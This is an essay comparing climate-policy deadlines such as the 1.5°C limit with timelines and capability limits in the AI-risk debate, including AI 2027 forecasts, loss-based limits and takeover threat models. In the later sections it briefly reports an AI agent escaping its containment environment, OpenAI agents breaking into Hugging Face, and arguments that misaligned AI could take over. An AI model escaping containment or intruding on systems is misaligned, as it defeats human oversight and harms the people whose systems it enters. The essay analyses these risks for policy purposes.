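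Rogelj had already warned in *Overconfidence in overshoot* against relying on central estimates. Even the older pathways with "no or limited" overshoot had about a one-in-six chance of reaching 2°C. In that case, returning to 1.5°C would mean removing five times as much CO2 as planned. There is also a one-in-six chance that the planet will warm by more than 0.2°C after CO2 emissions reach net zero. The world would then have to remove CO2 just to stop the warming.

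These are net amounts, so people would also have to remove any CO2 they still emitted. Forests that store carbon can burn, and fires become more likely as the world warms. Machines that filter CO2 from the air are expensive, and their use has so far grown more slowly than targeted. Zeke Hausfather, a climate researcher, told Axios that reversing 0.1°C of overshoot would cost $22 trillion even if the price of permanent removal fell to $100 a tonne. The average price at the time was well over $300. At $300, removing 320 Gt would cost $96 trillion.

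Robert Watson, a former head of the IPCC, and two other British scientists think it is foolish to plan on passing 1.5°C and cooling the planet later. Dana Jacobs of the Carbon Removal Alliance, an industry group, replied that the world should do everything possible to avoid overshoot but also prepare for it. Jacobs added that some sectors have no ready alternative to emitting CO2, so they will need carbon removal anyway. Both positions can be right, because developing removal is sensible insurance against bad luck but stops being insurance when a government counts on it in deciding how much to emit.

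Solar geoengineering could also extend the deadline, by making the world appear to have met the limit while CO2 kept building up. Watson and his coauthors also reject relying on it.

Rogelj proposes replacing overshoot with "peak and decline". Governments would choose an explicit maximum for warming, possibly above 1.5°C, reach net zero in time to stay below it, and then remove CO2 at a sustainable rate. UNEP adopted some of this language in its September 2026 report, telling governments to plan for an "overshoot, peak and decline pathway". Unlike a goal of returning to 1.5°C in 2100, an explicit maximum would again give voters a limit that they could see a government fail to meet.

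### Whether to declare the limit dead

In 2023 Legal Planet's *The IPCC Should Just Say 1.5 C is Dead* argued for announcing early that the 1.5°C goal was dead. Its example is a seven-year-old who ignores a parent's repeated warnings that there is still just enough time to walk to school, but gets moving on hearing that it is too late and they will have to drive. The IPCC had just issued another warning of a "rapidly closing window", and American cable news spent 12 minutes on it. An announcement that one of the two Paris goals was dead would have received far more attention.

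Honesty was also an issue. Guterres was still calling 1.5°C achievable with "a quantum leap in climate action". But Malte Meinshausen, a coauthor of the IPCC report, told the Associated Press that the world was "pretty much locked into 1.5".

Adaptation planners also need a realistic forecast. UNEP projects warming this century of 2.8°C under current policies, 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges, and 2.1°C if they also meet their net zero targets. A city that builds flood defences for 1.5°C is likely to build them too low. Rogelj adds that planners can't assume a later return to 1.5°C, because the world is discussing overshoot only after failing to meet its earlier goals.

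Those who want to keep the 1.5°C limit fear that governments will relax their efforts if it is declared lost. Climate Analytics, a research institute that advises vulnerable countries, accepts that warming will exceed 1.5°C. But its *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) criticises UNEP's September report for mentioning a fossil fuel phase-out only once, in passing. It also objects that the report gives too little attention to studies in which the fastest possible emissions cuts bring warming back well below 1.5°C by 2100, and that it doesn't remind governments of what they have promised.

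Small island states have the most to lose if the limit is abandoned. Palau's president, Surangel Whipps Jr, said it was "hard to overstate the depth of emotion" among people who had fought to put 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement, according to Changemakr Asia's *A landmark UN report says the world will overshoot* (2026). Sea level is likely to rise another five to ten centimetres by 2050, and UNEP's September report projects that this will double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific (Health Policy Watch). The limit also gives these countries a legal argument. In a 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice treated 1.5°C as the main temperature goal governments had agreed on under the Paris Agreement. Governments could more easily escape that standard if everyone agreed it no longer applied.

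The two sides are partly talking about different things. The world can no longer keep warming from passing 1.5°C, but 1.5°C can still be a standard for judging governments' plans and a level to return to. Officials can admit that warming will pass the limit without giving up these uses of it, as UNEP has tried to do. Edward Parson, an environmental law professor, did so in a 2023 radio interview, saying that the world would pass 1.5°C but that cutting emissions remained a huge priority.

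Whether admitting that warming will pass 1.5°C makes governments cut emissions less is still disputed. The failed summit in Antalya is poor evidence either way, because governments were already quarrelling over fossil fuels and finance before UNEP declared the opportunity lost. Without better evidence, the case for admitting it openly is stronger, because bad forecasts definitely harm people who rely on them for planning, and the harm from admitting it is still speculative.

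### What the limit achieved

The draft agreement in Antalya credited the Paris Agreement with lowering expected warming from more than 4°C, "according to some projections", to around 2.6°C. This overstates the progress, because it compares some of the highest old forecasts with a future in which every country carries out its plans.

Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* reports that, according to UNEP's 2025 report, projected warming was 3°C to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Current policies now lead to 2.8°C. The fall of 0.2°C to 0.7°C equals the warming from 10 to 35 years of current emissions, so it matters a great deal even though the world will miss 1.5°C. But most of the fall came early, and EconoTimes' *UNEP Says the World Can No Longer Avoid a 1.5°C Warming Overshoot* (2026) reports that progress has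 stalled since 2021.

Small year-to-year changes in projected warming mean little. In 2025 Guterres welcomed a fall in projected warming from 2.6°C to 2.3°C if countries fully meet their pledges. A year later the projection was back at 2.6°C. IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026) attributes the increase to changes in which countries take part in the Paris Agreement and new estimates of past emissions. Rogelj mainly blames the reversal of climate policies in the United States.

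Other causes lowered the projections too. Renewable electricity capacity has grown three times faster than forecasters expected in 2015, largely because solar and wind power became cheap. Solar panels were already getting cheaper before the Paris Agreement, and a country may build a solar farm simply to save money. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. Growth in greenhouse gas emissions slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since. But no one can observe a world with the same cheap solar panels and no temperature limit, so there is no reliable way to tell how much each cause contributed.

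The effect of the 1.5°C limit is even harder to separate from that of the 2°C limit. The clearest sign of a separate effect is that many governments promise net zero by 2050. That date follows the IPCC's 2018 timetable for 1.5°C, which was about twenty years faster than the one for 2°C. The United Kingdom wrote it into law in June 2019, eight months after the IPCC's report. If all countries met their net zero targets, projected warming would fall from 2.6°C to 2.1°C. That half a degree may be the limit's largest achievement, but it depends on promises, many of which have no credible plan behind them.

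### Missed dates and trust

Reynolds believes missed deadlines do harm in two ways. Supporters may despair if they believe the point of no return has passed, and opponents can use the failed predictions to discredit environmentalists. He thinks the second danger is greatest when advocates respond by extending the deadline, as Rockström later did. Reynolds also cites older environmental predictions, such as Paul Ehrlich's 1968 claim that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s.

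This is plausible, but Reynolds presents it as his opinion and gives no measurements of trust. A fall in trust after a missed date would not prove him right, because politics and the pandemic also changed how people saw scientists. A convincing test would follow the same people before and after the date, and compare those who had heard of the deadline with those who had not.

The 2020 deadline would be a poor test in any case, because it was aimed mainly at the leaders of large economies and expired when the pandemic dominated the news and emissions were falling. The "12 years" slogan reached far more people, and it expires at about the time long-term warming is likely to pass 1.5°C. In 2030 campaigners will be able to say that the forecast of 1.5°C was accurate, and sceptics that civilisation did not collapse. How much trust scientists lose may depend on whether the public thinks they predicted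 1.5°C of warming or the collapse of civilisation.

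## Deadlines in the argument about AI risk

People who warn about advanced AI use deadlines much as climate campaigners do, but they have less evidence to base them on. Carbon budgets draw on more than a century of temperature and emissions records. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or impact. It depends on a few years of fast-changing trends and a lot of judgment. Forecasters also choose different levels. Some ask when AI will replace programmers, and others when it will be transformative, meaning capable enough to change civilisation as a whole.

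Deadlines in the argument about AI risk have several uses. Forecasters name the year when they expect a capability to arrive, while cautious planners look for the earliest year worth preparing for. Campaigners set dates by which governments should agree on rules. Some AI companies now propose stopping at a certain level of capability, whatever the year. Confusing these uses causes the same kind of trouble as mistaking the 1.5°C limit for a physical threshold. A forecast can be wrong without anyone breaking a promise, and governments can miss a treaty date without anything happening that day.

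### AI 2027 and its revisions

The year 2027 is AI's nearest equivalent of the "12 years" slogan. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of the next few years of AI progress. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's, during 2027. There are two endings, one in which the race to build more powerful AI continues and one in which it slows down.

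Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a prediction. In November 2025 its writers added a note saying they did not know when the AI in the scenario would arrive. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians, the years by which they thought arrival was as likely as not, were somewhat later. The medians were later because arrival could not come much before 2027 but could come decades after it. The "12 years" slogan similarly came from 2030, the early end of the IPCC's range for reaching 1.5°C.

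Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, has since moved his dates both earlier and later. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, use two main milestones. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI so capable that the company would rather rely on it alone for research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

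| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A few years before 2026 | AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs | Median of 2027 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |

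The milestones differ, so only the two estimates for the automated coder can be compared directly with each other, as can the two for the AI researcher. News articles emphasized the later dates published in December 2025, and *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) tried to correct the misunderstandings. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that the median for the automated coder then moved more than a year earlier within about three months.

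The scenario was specific enough to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July 2026, newer data had raised the figure to about 75%, which by the same calculation would move the end of that period to late 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

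The larger revision came in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

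METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed between 1.3 and 3 times the past rate, which would put AI's contribution anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.5 times. Like the remaining carbon budget, the date is sensitive to a quantity that nobody can measure precisely. The direction of recent errors matters too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the general public had all expected slower progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

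### Ord's case against naming one year

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that any single year misrepresents what forecasters know. In *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay from early 2026, he argues that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree widely, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume that the others rarely have better judgment. Many experts are also very unsure themselves. For example, Kokotajlo, a leading figure among those who expect advanced AI soon, gave a range of more than two decades.

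The table compares that forecast with Ord's. Kokotajlo was forecasting AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord was forecasting AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned, meaning its goals conflicted with human ones.

| Chance that it arrives by this year | Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Ord |
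|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | About 2029 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2038 |
| 90% | After 2050 | About 2126 |

Kokotajlo's most likely single year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The 1.5°C carbon budget also gives different dates for different odds, but the dates for the highest and lowest odds were only about 11 years apart. Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates were more than 23 years apart, and Ord's are 97 years apart.

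A broad forecast also explains part of the disagreement between people with short and long timelines. One person says that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says that it will more likely take ten or twenty. Both are right on Ord's distribution, which gives the shorter timeline a serious chance but makes the longer one more likely.

Planning for one date would be a mistake even if that date were the best guess. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term, with a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. A government that prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Politicians can also misuse a broad forecast by picking whichever plausible date suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of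 erupting next year and carries on as if it won't erupt.

The November revision supports Ord's advice more than it contradicts it. A planner who had treated the 2030 median as a deadline would have been unprepared for the revision, but the range had always included 2027. The new forecast is also still conditional on there being no deliberate slowdown.

Ord also worries about how people will react if a named year passes and the predicted event hasn't happened. Academics may hope that people will read the year as a median, but most people treat it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because so many people heard the scenario described as a precise prediction.

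The mid-2025 post *Consider chilling out in 2028* asks the online community that worries most about AI to "pause and reconsider" its focus on doom if the world in 2028 feels basically the same as it did in mid-2025. The post compares this to a stop-loss order, which investors place in advance so that they don't cling to a losing position. A commenter replied that most people with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so they would learn little from a quiet 2028. Agreeing in advance on a date to review the evidence is still a good idea, as long as the forecasts differ about what will have happened by then. Human survival is a poor test because almost everyone expected us to still be alive.

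### The case for early and concrete dates

Vague warnings are hard to disprove and hard to prepare for. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", so they made theirs as concrete and quantitative as they could, even though that meant describing only one of many possible futures. Their 65% and 75% grades were possible only because the predictions were this specific, since a forecast that AI would improve rapidly in 2025 could not have been graded.

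The other argument for focusing on early dates is that the world will be least prepared if transformative AI comes soon. Ord accepts this and thinks governments should put more effort into preparing for short timelines than the probabilities alone would justify. They also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear up, because it probably won't until the AI has arrived, and by then only crude responses will be left.

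The post *AI Risk timelines* (2026) takes this reasoning furthest. It argues that the deadline for preventing catastrophe should be the year by which artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a 10% chance of arriving, instead of the usual 50%. Using forecasts from public sites, it puts the 10% date in 2026 and calls for an immediate global pause. It argues that if astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing this year, humanity would be doing far more than it is about AI.

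This is a sensible rule for preparing, just as engineers build sea walls for storms worse than the median. Forecasters also disagree less about the 10% date than about the median, an advantage the post doesn't mention. In the table above, Kokotajlo's and Ord's 10% dates are about two years apart, while their medians are eight years apart.

A date by which an event has a 10% chance of happening has a serious weakness as a headline, because even when the estimate is accurate, the date passes without incident nine times out of ten. If the chance were 10% every year, someone who renewed the warning annually would have a 53% chance of seeing six quiet years in a row. The warnings would have been right each time, but the public would probably have stopped listening. Campaigners could reduce this risk by giving the odds along with the date, although the "12 years" climate deadline suggests that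 the condition attached to a date is what people forget first.

The forecasts behind the 10% figure define "weak AGI" with four tests, including a school mathematics exam and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A commenter on the post objected that an AI could pass all four without being dangerous. The author replied that a single system able to pass them all would be general enough to automate AI research, and so to improve itself rapidly. The commenter answered that a company could train one model on just those tasks, and suggested forecasting automated AI research directly. Automated AI research is a better milestone, and Lifland and colleagues now use it. But as the post's author points out, waiting to confirm it might take us past the point of no return.

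### Dates for governments

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to reach an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Less than a month before that deadline, governments have not reached one. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was still urging the UN Security Council to have countries adopt shared standards.

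Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Less than two weeks have passed, so there is no result to judge yet.

An agreement reached after either date could still be useful, because neither date is a forecast of when AI will become uncontrollable. The dates' value depends on whether people can tell that governments have missed them. This is fairly easy to tell with the call for red lines, because people can check whether an agreement has limits and enforcement. But governments could meet the deadline for a "framework" with a document that restricts nobody. Neither call assigns specific duties to specific countries, unlike the 2020 emissions target that developed countries missed.

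### Limiting how well AI predicts text

A limit on capability avoids guessing a year. Companies build a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, it is trained on tasks such as writing code and solving problems, with rewards for good answers.

Pretraining loss measures how well the model does after the first stage. For each piece of text, take the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

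loss = average of −ln(probability)

Perplexity expresses the same result as a number of choices. A model that always gave the right answer a probability of one in eight would have a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower scores, so an upper limit on capability means a lower limit on loss.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this measure in November 2026 and published the company's own scores (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Under his proposal, AI companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

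A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued more broadly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

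These limits would be policy benchmarks, like 1.5°C. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, a value judgment like the one climate negotiators faced over how much warming is "dangerous". But the proposal is much less complete than the Paris Agreement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

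A limit that can loosen is sensible if safety actually improves, but it is also open to misuse. Oliver Geden described how governments can enlarge carbon budgets on paper when the budgets run out. Similarly, a company under commercial pressure could decide that its safeguards were good enough, and without an outside judge nobody could overrule it.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, the most basic being that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) give the figures for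 four OpenAI models. The score combines results on many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A company could avoid the limit by changing its training in ways that worsen the loss without making the model any weaker. Under the limit, companies would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica reports that Anthropic also warns in its reply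 that, if pretraining were limited, companies could use the time gained to find better ways to train models.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, noticed a similar weakness in laws. Governments were basing their rules on the assumption that AI advances through ever larger pretraining, while companies were turning to other methods, such as giving models more time to reason before they answer. Pretraining has kept improving since then, contrary to Caputo's suggestion that it might be reaching its limit, but the warning about rules that cover only one route to capability still applies.

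Loss still has advantages over the obvious alternative, a limit on computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers loss a much better measure, because much of the recent acceleration has come from using computing power more efficiently. Those gains lower the loss, but a limit on computing power would miss them. Kaplan proposes tracking loss together with a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. That would close the gaps he describes, but several measures are harder to turn into a single limit that the public can follow.

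### Why AI has no carbon budget

The table of OpenAI models also shows why nobody can calculate an equivalent of the carbon budget for AI risk. Carbon budgets can be calculated because warming rises almost in proportion to total emissions, at a nearly constant rate (the TCRE). AI has no such constant, as GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores 22 points apart.

Even the scores have no natural unit, whereas a tonne of CO2 is the same amount everywhere. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that someone who scores 6 out of 10 in a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who scores 4. A rating based on winning chances, like those of chess players, has a more meaningful scale. But equal steps on that scale, such as raising the chance of beating a rival from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, don't mean equal gains in mathematical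 ability. In other indexes, as with IQ, the size of a step depends on the assumptions of whoever built the scale.

Suppose researchers agreed on an index anyway, and it stood at 100 and rose by 10 points a year. If AI became impossible to control at 120, the world would have two years left. If that happened at 200, it would have ten. No one knows which is closer to the truth, or whether a danger point exists. An AI countdown therefore lacks an equivalent of the best-supported number in the climate countdown.

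AI development is easier to control than carbon emissions in one respect, because far fewer parties are involved. The climate has billions of emitters, while a handful of companies build the most advanced AI and perhaps a dozen or two governments matter. A few companies could compare their measurements, inspect one another and stop together, which billions of motorists could not do. But one company may be enough to cause a disaster. A country that ignores a climate treaty adds only its own share of the warming, whereas if a single AI could escape human control, other companies' caution would not make up for the one company that built it.

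### Whether the risk is a cliff

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the danger from AI is a single irreversible failure. In their view, engineers grow an AI through training rather than choosing its goals line by line, so it will end up with goals nobody intended. If it is also far more capable than humanity, it will achieve those goals, and people will not survive. Developers can learn from mistakes only while AI is too weak to take over. The first AI that can take over will be in a situation that no earlier test could reproduce, and if developers have got it wrong, nobody will be left to try again.

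Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that continued AI development would kill everyone, but they do not claim to know when. They compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings more money and the top one kills everyone, but no one knows which rung is the top. Like an uncertain tipping point, this gives a reason to stop early but does not set a date.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route to a similar loss in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also from 2025. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, that need weakens, and people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI seizes power. Each step may look reasonable, because a company that keeps slower human staff loses to one that doesn't. Eventually people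 may be unable to reverse the process. The closest climate parallel is an ice sheet, whose loss can become irreversible long before anyone notices.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, see less reason to expect a catastrophe of either kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations, laws and habits adapt slowly even when the technology advances fast. This would give society time to absorb much of the harm. They recommend resilience, such as better defences against cyberattacks, over policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

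These writers disagree mainly about how quickly capability turns into power and whether small failures prepare people for large ones. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment meant to contain it. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite this as a failure that a company survived and responded to. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the agent was too weak to take over, so the episode is little evidence about one that could. It shows that warnings can come before a catastrophe, but leaves open whether a much stronger system would give one.

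The shape of the risk also affects whether companies would cooperate. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, wide uncertainty about the threshold destroyed cooperation because the loss was small compared with the cost of avoiding it. Companies don't all believe that the top rung means extinction. If they did, each would have a selfish reason to stop well below it, but a company that expects AI to be a normal technology sees only what it would lose by holding back. OpenAI says its own pause came "at a real competitive cost".

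### Advice from a climate campaigner

In the 2026 essay *Notes from the other existential risk*, a longtime climate campaigner says the AI debate is repeating old mistakes. "We built a cliff that wasn't there", the campaigner writes of the 1.5°C limit. The number focused attention and gave advocates something to hold governments to. But many people came to see it as a cliff edge, and when 2024 was more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, campaigners had to quickly explain that they hadn't lost and that every fraction of a degree mattered.

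The essay suggests that people arguing about when AGI will arrive, and how to define it, may be treating it as another cliff. It offers a "hunch" that nobody will be able to identify the moment when AI flips from safe to dangerous, and recommends looking for preparations that would help in any scenario. This is good advice about communication, but the lack of a cliff at 1.5°C isn't evidence about whether AI has one. Scientists can say that harm doesn't jump at 1.5°C because they have studied heat, crops and ice at different temperatures. They have no such record for AI more capable than people.

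The campaigner also regrets that the climate movement treated adaptation as surrender. In 1992 Al Gore dismissed faith in adaptation as "a kind of laziness", and adaptation stayed underfunded long after he changed his mind. Researchers at GovAI, a research institute, similarly argue that preventing dangerous AI systems gets harder as more companies become able to build them, so society should also work on reducing the damage. If they are right, the advantage of having only a few developers may not last. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that nobody can adapt to extinction, so whether this lesson applies to AI depends on whether people could survive the harm.

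Another lesson is not to count on a crisis to force action. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not change climate policy in proportion to the problem. The campaigner expects the same of the 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, because there is no broad movement to keep up the pressure once news coverage fades. The essay also warns against writing off China, which once resisted binding climate targets but now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels.

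Its author admits that the comparison has limits. People hope AI will bring large benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that nobody claimed for fossil fuels, so restraint is harder to argue for. Climate scientists also spent decades building a consensus, which researchers on AI risk do not have and may not have time to build.

In the essay, the campaigner blames constant doomsday messages for denial and helplessness. The experiments on climate deadlines found little sign of this in the average reader, but the campaigner's other complaint, that experts talk about the dangers that worry experts, has better support. When Anthropic asked people about their concerns, 64% chose job losses and only 27% chose AI that escapes human control, the least common choice. At a recent UN meeting on AI, the loudest applause went to a call for action on AI's effects on children. In 2025 tests of campaign messages,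 extinction risk mobilised people least. A date for human extinction may therefore bring fewer people onto the streets than a nearer and more familiar threat, even if extinction is the greater danger.

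## How a deadline changes estimates of tractability

The deadline people have in mind affects how they choose to reduce the risks of AI. A treaty that takes six years to negotiate looks useless to someone who expects transformative AI in four. Donors and careers advisers often compare problems partly by their tractability, which is how much of a problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve. A deadline can make this estimate much too high or much too low.

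The usual increase is a doubling. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, published by a careers advice organisation, uses the word "solvability" for the fraction of the remaining problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the direct effort on it. It is one of three factors:

good done by an extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

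Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, and neglectedness is the proportion by which an extra dollar increases existing spending. Suppose solving a problem would do 1,000 units of good, the world spends $10 million a year on it, and doubling that spending would solve 10% of the problem. Another $10 million would do 100 units of good, or 10 units per million dollars. If the world already spent $100 million a year, solving the same 10% would take another $100 million, so each extra million would do one unit of good.

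80,000 Hours gives a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as a certainty of solving 10% of it. Tractability can therefore describe either gradual progress or a gamble on a breakthrough.

### Why each doubling might buy the same progress

An estimate of tractability based on one doubling of funding is a good guide to the next only if each doubling produces about the same progress. In that case, going from $1 million to $2 million would help about as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, a pattern economists call logarithmic returns.

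One argument for this assumption comes from ignorance. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* considers problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, where nobody knows the cost even to the nearest factor of ten. It assumes that spending achieves nothing until it reaches some threshold, and then solves the problem completely. If the threshold is equally likely to fall within any doubling between a lowest plausible cost x and a highest plausible cost y, the chance of success after spending z is:

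chance = ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

Suppose that fusion could cost anything from $1 billion to $1,024 billion, a range of ten doublings. Each doubling of spending adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, so spending $32 billion gives a 50% chance and $64 billion gives 60%.

Fields that contain many different problems can show the same pattern, because people tend to solve the easier ones first. Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that the running total of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly in a straight line while resources grew exponentially, though other things may also explain this. He expects the rule to work less well for very new fields, where returns may be higher, and for nearly finished ones, where they may be lower.

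Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that logarithmic returns limit how much tractability can vary. If doubling the resources solves 10% of a typical problem, then a problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to make the same progress. Few solvable problems are that hard. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable, and people rarely find an important, neglected problem that easy. The exceptions include problems that may be impossible, such as teleportation, and jobs where every unit of work achieves the same amount, such as clearing a pile of rubbish.

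The rule can also mislead when people apply it to one approach instead of a whole problem. *ITN 201* (Lizka, 2025) gives the example of technical research on AI alignment. Lizka thinks no amount of money for this research could reduce the risk from rogue AI to about zero, so repeatedly doubling the funding would reach a limit on how much risk it could remove.

### Doubling the staff before a deadline

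None of these arguments includes a date. With a deadline, only work finished in time counts, and doubling a field's staff is no longer the same as doubling its total work.

In an imaginary research field, each doubling of total work solves another 10% of the problem, and 32 researcher-years solve half of it. Eight people work in the field, which has already had 24 researcher-years of work. The last three columns show how many percentage points of the problem different kinds of extra help would solve.

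| Deadline | Solved without extra help | Eight more researchers who start now | Eight more who first train for two years | One extra researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 50% | 3.2 | 0 | 0.44 |
| In 5 years | 60% | 7.0 | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| In 13 years | 70% | 8.6 | 7.5 | 0.11 |

Doubling the total work would solve another 10% of the problem whatever the deadline. But if the deadline is only a year away, doubling the staff increases the total work by just a quarter, which would solve about a third as much. If the new researchers need that whole year for training, doubling the staff adds no progress before the deadline.

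One extra researcher-year, however, is worth four times as much with a one-year deadline as with a 13-year deadline, because the field will do less work in total before a closer deadline. This is the main argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) for working on risks that might come early. A close deadline is a reason for trained people to start immediately, but also a reason not to recruit beginners.

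In one of Cotton-Barratt's models, extra work attracts more people, so the field's total work stays 1% larger from then on. With logarithmic returns, the benefit is then the same whenever the deadline comes.

### A five-year project and a four-year deadline

Suppose a project takes five years and is worth 100 units if it finishes before transformative AI arrives, but nothing otherwise. Someone who assumes that AI will arrive in exactly four years will value the project at zero, while someone who assumes six years will value it at the full 100. The estimate changes this much even though no forecaster can tell whether AI will arrive in four years or six.

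Averaging over the possible dates gives a steadier answer. In Forethought's essay on broad timelines, Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The project therefore has about a four in five chance of paying off, so its expected value is about 80 units.

With a 20% loss, the slow project's full value only has to be more than 1.25 times that of a project with immediate results for it to be the better choice. If AI had a 50% chance of arriving first, the slow project would have to be more than twice as valuable, and if the chance were 90%, more than ten times. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord accepts that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, but thinks the best slow projects can have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternatives.

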